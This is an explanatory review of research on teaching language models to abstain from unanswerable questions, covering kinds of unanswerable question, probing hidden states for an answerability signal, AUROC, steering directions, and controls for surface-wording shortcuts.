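# Training language models to abstain, and what it does to their internal signal of answerability

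## Background: questions a model should not simply answer

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them many questions that have no good answer. Abstention means declining to give a substantive answer because a reliable one is not available. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know" or "The text does not say", or by asking the user for a missing detail. A model that fails to abstain usually hallucinates, which means it gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported.

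Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals of harmful requests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of test questions, leaves out harmful requests and counts any response that withholds a direct answer, even if it answers part of the question. The second definition is more useful for making a model reliable, because harmful requests usually do have answers.

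### Six kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond this model's knowledge | "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" | "I don't know", or a web search if the model has that tool |
| Not settled by the given text | A passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" | "The passage mentions the treaty but does not name it." |
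| Unknowable | "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" | "Nobody can know that yet", perhaps with some open speculation |
| Structurally impossible | "What is 7 divided by 0?" | "Division by zero is undefined, so there is no value." |
| Underspecified | "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" | "How much does she weigh?" |
| False-premise | "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" | "She won two, in 1903 and 1911. There was no third." |

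The question about Schlingensief's occupation has an answer: he was a German theatre and film director. Wen and colleagues use it as an example of a subject on which a model has little knowledge, though another model may well answer correctly. The line between the questions a given model answers correctly and those it does not is called its knowledge boundary. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, draw that line by testing the model before any abstention training. They label the questions it answers correctly "known" and the rest "unknown". These labels apply only to the model tested, so a developer who switches models has to label the questions again.

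The whale treaty example comes from Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*. The same passage names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which could be mistaken for the answer because it appears nearby and seems to be the right type. A different document could answer that question. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, wanted questions that would stay unanswerable even with extra context. They gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, for a dataset named SelfAware. The question about 2050 is one of their examples. Some of the labels are less convincing than others. Under "too many variables" they list a problem in which John has 24 dollars, spends 3 or 5 a week, and wants to know how long the money will last. A sensible person would answer that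 it will last eight weeks if he spends 3 dollars a week, or just under five weeks if he spends 5.

Division by zero breaks a formal rule, so nobody has to judge whether an answer exists. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, built matched sets of answerable and impossible questions in mathematics and programming. They found models giving 0 as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined.

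For the question about the dog's dose, from Kirichenko and colleagues, a bare "I don't know" can be the wrong kind of abstention because the owner can supply the missing number. False-premise questions need a correction, since "I don't know" would leave the mistake uncorrected and, in the prize example, even suggest that a third prize exists. Whether a premise is false can be unclear. Du and Hu offer "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" as an example, but carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, and the question misleads only if it means oxygen alone.

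The kinds also overlap. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, classify questions about invented books, such as "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", under limits of knowledge, although these questions also assume that the book exists. *PhantomBench* (2026) gives some support to that choice, with evidence that a model's behaviour on made-up concepts is a good guide to its behaviour on real but rare ones. "I don't know of a novel by that name" is a good response whether the problem is seen as a limit of knowledge or a false assumption.

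Telling the kinds apart matters most when a model can do something other than stop. An assistant may be able to ask the user for a missing detail or search for a fact it lacks, but it has to choose the right one. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could attribute a failure to the question or to their own limits. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, scored 69.8 out of 100 at identifying faulty questions and 4.0 at identifying its own limits. Both are F1 scores, which penalise missed cases and false alarms together. Reasoning at length before answering often made attribution worse. On mathematics problems, the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 at identifying its own limits, and its reasoning version scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning makes a model treat problems as if a solution must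 exist, so that it attributes its failures to the question.

### Answerability, correctness and safety refusal

Answerability is whether a question, together with any context provided, has an answer that a model should attempt. By this definition, the Schlingensief question is answerable and the other five in the table are not. A model that would get the Schlingensief question wrong should still abstain, but because of a limitation in the model rather than in the question.

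Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, separates the correctness of an answer from the answerability of a question by sorting questions into three groups: answerable and correctly answered, answerable and wrongly answered, and unanswerable. The usual abstention method computes the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer, and withholds answers below a threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that confidence averaged 0.77 for the correct group, −0.23 for the wrong group and −0.05 for the unanswerable group, in standardised units. A threshold can therefore stop many wrong answers and many answers to unanswerable questions, but the score barely distinguishes between the two. The samples were small, with 300 questions for most models, though the pattern broadly held in all five models that Wagner tested. On real questions from Reddit, confidence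 was little better than chance at identifying false premises.

Safety refusal is different from abstaining for lack of an answer. When a user asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, good instructions exist and the model could probably produce them. It declines because its developers trained it to treat the request as harmful, and no search result or measurement would change that. The two are confused partly because a model can say "I can't help with that" in either case, so an evaluator who counts refusals by keyword will group them together.

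### How training changes the responses

Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. They then train it further to shape how it responds to users.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with the responses it should give, adjusting its weights to make those responses more probable. To teach abstention, a developer includes prompts paired with "I don't know" (an abstention target) or a request for the missing detail (a clarification target).

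Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used version. Wen and colleagues cite two groups that used DPO to reduce over-abstention after supervised fine-tuning had made their models too cautious. Over-abstention means declining questions that the model could have answered correctly.

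In reinforcement learning the model has no reference response to copy. It writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. An and Xu use a group-based version called GRPO. The model writes several responses to one question, and each response *i* with reward *r* gets an "advantage" that compares it with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

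If one response in four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the rewarded response has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training makes the rewarded response more likely and the others less likely. If only correct answers are rewarded, "I don't know" becomes less likely along with the wrong answers.

These methods affect abstention even when nobody intends them to. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose makers released a copy after each stage of training, and measured how often it abstained when it should. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO tended to raise this rate for most kinds of question. The exception was questions with a detail missing from their context, for which the rate fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data held few such prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for output that can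 be verified as correct, made abstention worse. Anyone who adds abstention training to a pipeline like this therefore has to account for the effects of later stages.

### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which later layers build on. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. Studies of abstention often read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer.

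A probe is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to read a property such as answerability from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. A probe that works shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting a different property. If all the unanswerable questions are philosophical and all the answerable ones are about history, it can succeed by distinguishing philosophy from history. Itai and colleagues guard against this with pairs of questions that share a template, such as "When did the film Casino Royale come out?" and "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?"

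AUROC, a common score for probes, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen unanswerable question above a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It measures only ranking, so a working system still needs a threshold.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states while it writes. Itai and colleagues compute this direction by taking the average hidden state for questions that call for abstention and subtracting the average for their answerable partners. In one test, they asked Qwen3-4B when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, without saying which bill. The model confidently answered 1940. When they added the direction for ambiguity, it asked the user to specify the bill.

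Comparing directions inside a model can help check whether safety refusal is separate there as well as in principle. Du and Hu computed one direction for structural impossibility and one for safety refusal in each of 11 models. The cosine between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.087, and they conclude that the safety-refusal pathway does not use the signal of impossibility. Itai and colleagues found cosines between 0.09 and 0.19 in Qwen3-4B for the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm, and conclude that these directions share a common component. The two teams studied different questions, but their cosines are similar. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so both teams found a small overlap, larger than chance, and described it differently.

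The steering results probably matter more. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, this also affected the models' responses to questions about missing knowledge. In one case, Qwen3-4B did not recognise an invented film character, but after the subtraction it named an actress who was also invented. This evidence comes from two small models, but it is a reason to check safety behaviour after any attempt to make a model abstain more or less.

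### From reading tests to assistants that decline

Much of the current work goes back to reading comprehension. In the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD, the accompanying paragraph answered every question, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. Systems of the time estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when that probability passed a threshold. The best system reached 66.3 on a word-overlap score, against 89.5 for people. Abstaining every time would have scored 48.9, because 48.9% of the test questions were unanswerable.

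*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) objected that earlier work treated unanswerable questions as alike. Legal experts reviewed 573 of them and found that 32% of the relevant ones were vague or ambiguous. Nearly all the relevant, well-formed ones asked for something that a privacy policy could reasonably contain but the policy in question did not. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) similarly sorted 800 questions in six languages, separating failures to retrieve the right document from ill-defined and false-premise questions.

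Large language models changed the task because they can answer from memory, with no paragraph to check against. In 2023 Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised unanswerable questions with an F1 score of 75.47, against 84.93 for two human volunteers, on samples of only 100 questions. Developers were already starting to fine-tune models on "I don't know" responses. In 2025 Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that larger models abstained hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning did 24% worse on average than the models they started from. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write "I don't know", with a sentence in each prompt that signals how much an abstention is worth.

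Most of these tests judge a model by its responses alone, so they cannot show whether a model that returns a number for an impossible expressionDid not encode the impossibility or encoded it and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues saw a hint of the second possibility in reasoning models, which often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. More generally, hidden states often separate answerable from unanswerable questions even when the model answers both.

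If the model has no internal signal of answerability, the training examples have to teach it to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but if the signal is already present, training may only need to change the readout, which is how later computation turns the information in the hidden states into a response. If the model abstains more often after training, it may be using the signal better, or it may have become more willing to decline anything that resembles its training examples. The responses can look the same in both cases on a familiar test set.

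## Measuring the answerability signal before training

Before any training, a developer can test whether a model's hidden states already separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The test requires access to the model's weights and a few hundred labelled questions, but little computing power. Wagner tested five models on one laptop. Interpreting the result is harder, because a probe can score almost perfectly from the wording alone if the questions are badly chosen.

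### The procedure

1. Build pairs of questions that differ only in whether they have an answer. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, paired the currency of Japan with the currency of Atlantis, and the Python expression max([3,1,4]) with max([]), which raises an error because an empty list has no maximum. For questions about a passage, keep the question and swap in a similar passage that lacks the answer. Reserve some pairs for choosing settings (the validation set) and others for the final test, and never split a pair between them.
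2. Run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt. The best layer differs between models, so compare several on the validation set.
3. Use the training questions to fit a logistic probe or compute a difference-of-means direction. Either one turns a hidden state into a single score.
4. Score the test questions and compute the AUROC. If the score has to trigger a decision, choose a threshold on the validation set.
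5. Add the direction to the hidden states while the model answers, and count how often it abstains.

A logistic probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting finds the weights w and the constant b that make the training labels most probable. A hidden state has thousands of numbers and the training set may have only hundreds of questions, so some combination of weights will nearly always fit the training set well. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

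The difference-of-means direction needs no fitting. With M unanswerable and N answerable training questions, it is

v = (1/M) Σ h(unanswerable) − (1/N) Σ h(answerable)

The score of a new question is h · v / ‖v‖, which measures how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

Suppose a model's hidden states had only two numbers. Two answerable training questions have hidden states (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average (2, 1). Two unanswerable ones have (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). The direction is (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The answerable training questions average 2 on this score and the unanswerable ones average 7, so a simple threshold is the midpoint, 4.5. Four test questions then score as follows:

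| Test question | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Answerable | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Unanswerable | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Unanswerable | (6, 5) | 7.6 |

The threshold flags both unanswerable questions but also one answerable question. The unanswerable question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an unanswerable and an answerable question, so the AUROC is 0.75.

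Now suppose a second dataset has longer passages, which adds (0, 5) to every hidden state. Every score rises by 4. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too, but all four scores now exceed the threshold of 4.5 and the classifier calls every question unanswerable. A direction can therefore rank questions equally well on new data even when the old threshold no longer separates them.

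### Results on reading comprehension

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that invents an answer still represents the fact that the passage doesn't contain one. They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google searches paired with Wikipedia paragraphs) and MuSiQue (questions that require facts from several paragraphs). For each combination of model and dataset, they trained a logistic probe on the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

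Their results for Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, show the gap between behaviour and hidden states. All the figures are F1 scores for identifying unanswerable questions:

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's responses, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| The model's responses, prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
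| Probe on the last layer, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Probe on the first layer, plain prompt | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

The probe did well even though the plain prompt never mentioned abstaining, so it was probably not just detecting a model about to write "unanswerable".

Unlike AUROC, though, F1 has no fixed chance level. Based on the number of questions in each test set, a classifier that called everything unanswerable would score about 67 on SQuAD 2.0, 82 on Natural Questions and 57 on MuSiQue. The probe beats this classifier by more than 20 points on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue but by only about 5 on Natural Questions. The first-layer probe, which Slobodkin and colleagues intended as a baseline, scores below the classifier on all three datasets, so beating it shows little.

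Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, used the difference of means and let the model's behaviour decide which direction to keep. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions just before the response. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. They added each candidate to the hidden states for a validation set and measured how readily the model began its reply with "un", the first token of that word:

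steering score = average of [log p("un") − log(1 − p("un"))]

If a candidate raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the quantity in brackets rises from −2.2 to 2.2. The selected candidate was the one with the highest average. In both models tested, it came from near the middle of the network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

Lavi and colleagues used the same three datasets and added RepLiQA, whose questions are about invented documents that no model could have memorised. Each dataset supplied 2,000 test questions, half of them unanswerable. Their score was the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so a constant answer would get 33. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the direction averaged 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A logistic probe did slightly better, with 86.5 and 87.8.

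On datasets not used for fitting, the order mostly reversed. The share of unanswerable questions that the logistic probe caught fell by 30.2% on average, against 7.4% for the direction. A likely reason is that logistic fitting can use any feature that separates the training labels, including quirks of one dataset, while a difference of means is not optimized to separate them. On MuSiQue, however, the logistic probe transferred better.

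Much of the remaining error came from the threshold. Applied to Llama's hidden states, the direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0 correctly classified 97.9% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions but only 16.4% of the answerable ones. Keeping the same direction but choosing a new threshold on MuSiQue validation questions changed these figures to 76.7% and 77.2%. Lavi and colleagues recalibrated the direction but not the logistic probe, so the large advantage they report for the recalibrated direction comes partly from the extra labelled data.

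Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the dataset. In a manual check of 100 misclassified questions, 26 had the wrong label. One asked where the ileum is in the body and was labeled unanswerable, although the answer, the last part of the small intestine, is in the passage. A developer should check a sample of errors by hand before concluding that a signal is weak.

### Correct, wrong and unanswerable questions on two axes

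Besides measuring answer confidence, Wagner gave every SelfAware question a score from an answerability probe on the last token of the prompt. The table shows both averages for the correct, wrong and unanswerable groups in Gemma 2 2B, in standardised units:

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
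| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

With confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical axis, the correct group is at the top right, the wrong group at the top left and the unanswerable group at the bottom left. Confidence mostly shows whether the model's attempted answer was correct, and answerability shows whether the question had an answer. The other four models gave similar results.

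Correctly and wrongly answered questions both had the label "answerable" in training, so the probe may have had no reason to separate them. Wagner therefore retrained it without any wrongly answered questions. The new probe still ranked wrongly answered questions above unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in every model. It separated correct from wrong answers only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70.

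This matters for training because this kind of answerability signal can't be used to identify questions beyond the model's knowledge. Identifying those takes a second probe, trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Using the same hidden states, such a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.59 and 0.64 in the two smallest models, but 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger ones. These figures are imprecise because they are based on few correct answers: the models answered at most 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

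### How much comes from the wording

Wagner also compared the hidden-state probes with cheaper sources of information, on SelfAware and on CREPE. CREPE contains real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. Wagner used 500 of those and 500 sound ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over the five models:

| Source of the score | SelfAware | CREPE |
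|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, logistic probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference of means | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |

Most of the probe's success on SelfAware could come from the wording of the questions rather than from an internal signal of answerability. A bag-of-words classifier, which sees which words a question contains but not their order, scores 0.87 on SelfAware without using a language model (third row). SelfAware took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and the two sets differ in subject and vocabulary.

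CREPE removes most of that advantage because both kinds of question come from the same forum. The wording alone gives 0.59 and the hidden states give about 0.7 to 0.78, so there is still a modest signal.

The second row uses P(IK), the probability that "I know". Before the model answers, the researcher asks it "Can you correctly answer the following question? Answer yes or no." and records the probability of "yes". For Gemma 2 2B, that probability averaged 0.77 on answerable SelfAware questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones, for an AUROC of 0.88. The AUROC was 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.59 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. Asking whether a CREPE question had a false premise gave AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.67 in four models and 0.43, worse than chance, in the fifth.

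P(IK) is worth measuring before training because it requires only one short prompt and no access to hidden states. If it scores as well as the probe, the model can already express what the probe detects. In Wagner's tests, P(IK) never scored as well as the probe.

### Four controls

The SelfAware result shows why a text-only baseline should accompany every probe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, found an even stronger shortcut in RepLiQA. A classifier that saw the question without its document reached an AUROC of 0.982. Another, given only the word counts of the question and the passage, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.953. The hidden-state probes scored 0.916 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B. This makes it hard to interpret Lavi and colleagues' best reported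 result, an F1 of 96.4 for Llama on RepLiQA.

The SQuAD 2.0 results are much stronger. The text-only classifiers had balanced accuracies of 0.51 to 0.54, close to guessing, while the hidden-state probes reached 0.87 and 0.89. For questions that a given text does not answer, this is probably the best evidence that models carry a signal beyond surface wording.

#### Matched pairs

Itai and colleagues used a large language model to build their template pairs. The model marks the phrase that makes a real question answerable, then removes or replaces it. Simple rules and a second check by the model then discard faulty pairs. Of 1,000 pairs meant to test knowledge by replacing a real name with an invented one, 767 remained.

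Itai and colleagues then compared directions from these matched pairs with directions from unmatched questions, using 64 of each kind. For missing knowledge, for example, the unmatched set took its invented subjects from one dataset and its real ones from another. In Qwen3-4B, directions from the matched pairs changed the abstention rate more, both for ambiguous questions and for missing knowledge. But all the test questions came from the matched set, which favours directions built the same way.

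Matching does not remove every cue. The ambiguous version of a question is often shorter because it lacks a qualifier such as "2006", and a classifier could use the length. It therefore makes sense to run the text-only baseline on the matched pairs as well.

Du used matched pairs with a method that needs no unanswerable examples for training. It averages the hidden states of answerable questions to find their centre, then scores each question by its distance from that centre. Du tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Impossible mathematics questions, such as those asking for the largest prime or the real square root of −169, lay farther from the centre than their answerable partners, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84 on 50 pairs. On 30 pairs of Python expressions, the differences were large but reached statistical significance in only one model. On factual questions, Du found no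 reliable difference.

The factual result is based on ten pairs. Du argues that ten were enough because the same number had worked in an earlier mathematical test, but that holds only if the factual effect is just as large. The unanswerable factual questions lay slightly farther out in all three models, so a smaller effect may have gone undetected. For the mathematical result, Du scores the answerable questions against a centre computed from those same questions, which lowers their distances and inflates the AUROC. The mathematical gap is also widest at layers 2 to 5. Early layers mostly reflect the words themselves, so unusual phrases like "the last Fibonacci number" may explain part of the gap.

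A distance measure treats shifts in every direction alike, so it can also miss a signal that a trained probe finds. Wagner varied only the country in factual questions, using both familiar countries and obscure ones such as Nauru. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B identified the obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.80 for questions about capitals and 0.87 for questions about languages, while answer confidence did no better than chance. These questions all have answers, so the probe was detecting the model's knowledge boundary, or perhaps just how famous a country is.

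#### Transfer to a differently built set

If a probe has learned something general about answerability, it should also work on datasets that other people built differently. Wagner applied a probe trained on SelfAware to questions about real and invented countries, which share almost no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions. The AUROC in Gemma 2 2B was 0.76, and 0.64 with the training and test sets swapped. On CREPE, the SelfAware probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 across all five models, nearly as high as logistic probes trained on CREPE.

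Lavi and colleagues tested a larger shift, from questions about a passage to questions without one. After they reset the threshold, their directions had F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE. Both studies suggest that different kinds of unanswerable question share part of their signal, but also that a developer should expect a large drop in performance outside the training set, especially on questions with false premises.

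#### The choice of negatives

The unanswerable training examples, or negatives, determine what the probe has to distinguish. A quick way to make one is to delete the passage that accompanies a question. Zhang and colleagues compared this with keeping the original passage, which is on topic but lacks the answer. For example, one question is about the Western Bloc, but its passage covers the Eastern Bloc. They kept everything else the same, including the labelled examples, with real passages, used to convert each probe's scores into probabilities.

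On new SQuAD articles, keeping the passages in the negative examples raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.904 to 0.934 for Gemma-2-9B. Resetting the threshold cannot close this gap. The gains are moderate, but negatives with empty passages have another drawback. When Zhang and colleagues also used them for validation, probes at every layer they considered looked nearly perfect, but a probe can pass that test by detecting that the passage is missing.

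The advantage did not hold for every method. When the difference of means replaced logistic regression, empty passages worked slightly better as training negatives for Gemma on SQuAD, in a comparison that also used the model's output probabilities. Whichever negatives are used for training, the validation and test sets should contain the kind of near-miss passages expected in use.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained probes to distinguish scenarios containing the decisive evidence from the same scenarios without it. They then tested the probes on new scenarios to which they had added either evidence or an irrelevant sentence. Within each scenario, the probes almost always ranked the version with added evidence above the one with the irrelevant sentence. But with the threshold from training, balanced accuracy was only 0.64 for Qwen and 0.59 for Gemma. Thresholds chosen on other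 scenarios from the new set raised it to about 0.9.

### Testing whether the direction affects behaviour

A probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. Lavi and colleagues tested whether their direction affects behaviour by adding it to the hidden states at increasing strength. At the highest strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. When they subtracted the direction at the same strength, abstention fell to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively.

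The direction clearly controls abstention, but steering a model along it does not make the model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since the model soon declines nearly everything. A steering test should therefore always include answerable questions. The experiment is also somewhat circular. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction because it made the model write "un", so a strong effect on abstention was likely.

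Any large enough disturbance might change a model's behaviour, so it helps to test random directions of the same length. Itai and colleagues did this and saw no systematic change in abstention. It also helps to read the responses, because counting abstentions alone could misclassify responses that have broken down. At the highest strength they tested, more than 10% of Qwen3-4B's responses broke down, for example into repeated words.

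Their results also give a reason not to discard a direction just because it separates the questions poorly. For ambiguity, the hidden states of the clear and ambiguous versions overlapped heavily in the middle layers, much more than for missing knowledge. Steering along the ambiguity direction in those layers still changed how often the model abstained.

Steering adds something the model might never have produced by itself. Slobodkin and colleagues erased information instead. They modified Flan-UL2's last-layer hidden state at the first generated token so that no linear probe could recover answerability from it, while changing the state as little as possible. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 score of the model's own responses at identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Its score for the content of its answers to answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. This is better evidence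 than steering provides that the model was using the signal, at least for the questions on which it already abstained.

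## Finding out why the model answers anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have no answerability signal (a missing representation), or it may have one that does not affect the response (a failed readout). The two make different predictions and call for different remedies:

| | Missing representation | Failed readout |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, tested on questions the model answers anyway | Fails, apart from surface cues | Succeeds |
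| Prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | Raises abstention about equally on answerable and unanswerable questions | Raises abstention mostly on unanswerable questions |
| Steering along the signal | Finds no signal to strengthen | Changes how often the model abstains |
| Remedy | Varied examples that teach the distinction, or a tool that checks, such as a search engine or code interpreter | Abstention targets, a better prompt, or a probe that triggers abstention from outside |

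A developer should test the probe on the unanswerable questions that the model answers anyway, because a good overall score can hide a failure on them. Suppose a model abstains on 70 of 100 unanswerable questions and answers the other 30. A probe that flags 80 of the 100 looks successful, but the 20 it misses could all be among those 30. It would then flag only 10 of the 30 questions that the model wrongly answers.

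One model can have both problems, on different kinds of question. For questions about a passage, the results for Flan-UL2 point to a failed readout, because the model identified unanswerable questions much better when the prompt mentioned them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) reports a similar gap for underspecified questions, where models recognise the ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

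### Impossible mathematics and code

Du and Hu looked for the signal using their matched pairs of possible and impossible prompts, 800 in mathematics and 800 in Python. The two prompts in a pair use the same kind of operation, and prompt length does not predict which one is impossible.

Before computing the difference of means, they remove from every hidden state the 100 directions along which the answerable prompts vary most. These directions mainly reflect topic and phrasing. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting difference-of-means direction separated possible from impossible prompts before the model had written anything. The mean AUROC over the 22 combinations of model and dataset was 0.939, or 0.907 without removing those directions.

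This average hides large differences between categories. The table gives the mean AUROC for six of the 24, calculated from the scores that Du and Hu list for eight models:

| Category | Impossible example | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of a negative number | √−9 in the real numbers | 1.00 |
| Division by zero | 84 ÷ 0 | 0.99 |
| Undefined Python name | undef + 1 | 0.99 |
| Missing Python attribute | (5).append(1) | 0.77 |
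| Undefined trigonometric value | cot(0) | 0.77 |
| Inverse of a singular matrix | The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) | 0.77 |

The signal is strong where a single symbol, such as a zero or a minus sign, shows that the question is unanswerable. It is weaker where the model has to work this out, for example by noticing that one row of a matrix is a multiple of another. The cotangent of −540 degrees, the paper's leading example of a model answering despite an internal signal, belongs to one of the weaker categories. It remains plausible that the model makes errors like that because it doesn't represent the question as unanswerable, in which case a calculator might help more than examples of abstention.

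#### The route from signal to response

Du and Hu argue that the model answers anyway because of a failed readout. Their main evidence is the low cosine of 0.087 between the impossibility and safety-refusal directions. That figure depends partly on the removal step. With the full hidden states, the cosine averaged 0.240 and reached 0.781 in one case, though they attribute most of this overlap to shared topic and format.

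A model can respond well to an impossible prompt without safety refusal, by saying that the value is undefined or that the code raises an error. In samples of about 50 impossible prompts for each of eight combinations of model and dataset, the models never explicitly refused with a phrase such as "I cannot answer", but they pointed out the problem a little under half the time. So some route from the signal to the response already seems to exist, though it works for only some prompts.

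To study that route, Du and Hu built a second direction from the model's behaviour. They averaged the hidden states of impossible prompts that the model went on to flag as invalid, and subtracted the average for those it answered. This behaviour direction had a mean cosine of about 0.40 with the impossibility direction, which Du and Hu call a partial alignment, and 0.08 with the safety refusal direction. The true alignment with the impossibility direction may be closer, because each estimate used so few prompts that noise alone would lower the cosine.

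#### Steering

Du and Hu then steered four models along the impossibility direction. They added it on possible prompts, to see whether the models would start calling those prompts invalid. They subtracted it on impossible prompts that the models had flagged, to see whether the models would start answering. They used random directions of the same size as a control.

In Mistral-7B, steering by adding or subtracting the direction changed 33 to 44 percentage points more responses than the control did, in both domains. The results were less consistent in the other three models. In Qwen3-14B, the best effect on mathematics was 21 points, and at higher strengths most of its mathematical responses broke down into repetition or nonsense.

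This experiment leaves out the most important case, where the model answered an impossible prompt. A rougher test on 16 models included it. At the most effective strength, steering reduced wrong answers to impossible prompts by 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code, though these figures don't subtract the effect of steering along random directions. So the direction can influence the response, but strengthening it prevents only some of the failures.

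#### Base models and the limits of the result

The signal appears before instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In six base models, the impossibility direction separated the mathematics prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.977. Its cosine similarity with the safety refusal direction was also low, on average only 0.037 lower than in their instruction-tuned versions. A developer who wants a model to flag simple formal errors can therefore expect the signal to exist before fine-tuning.

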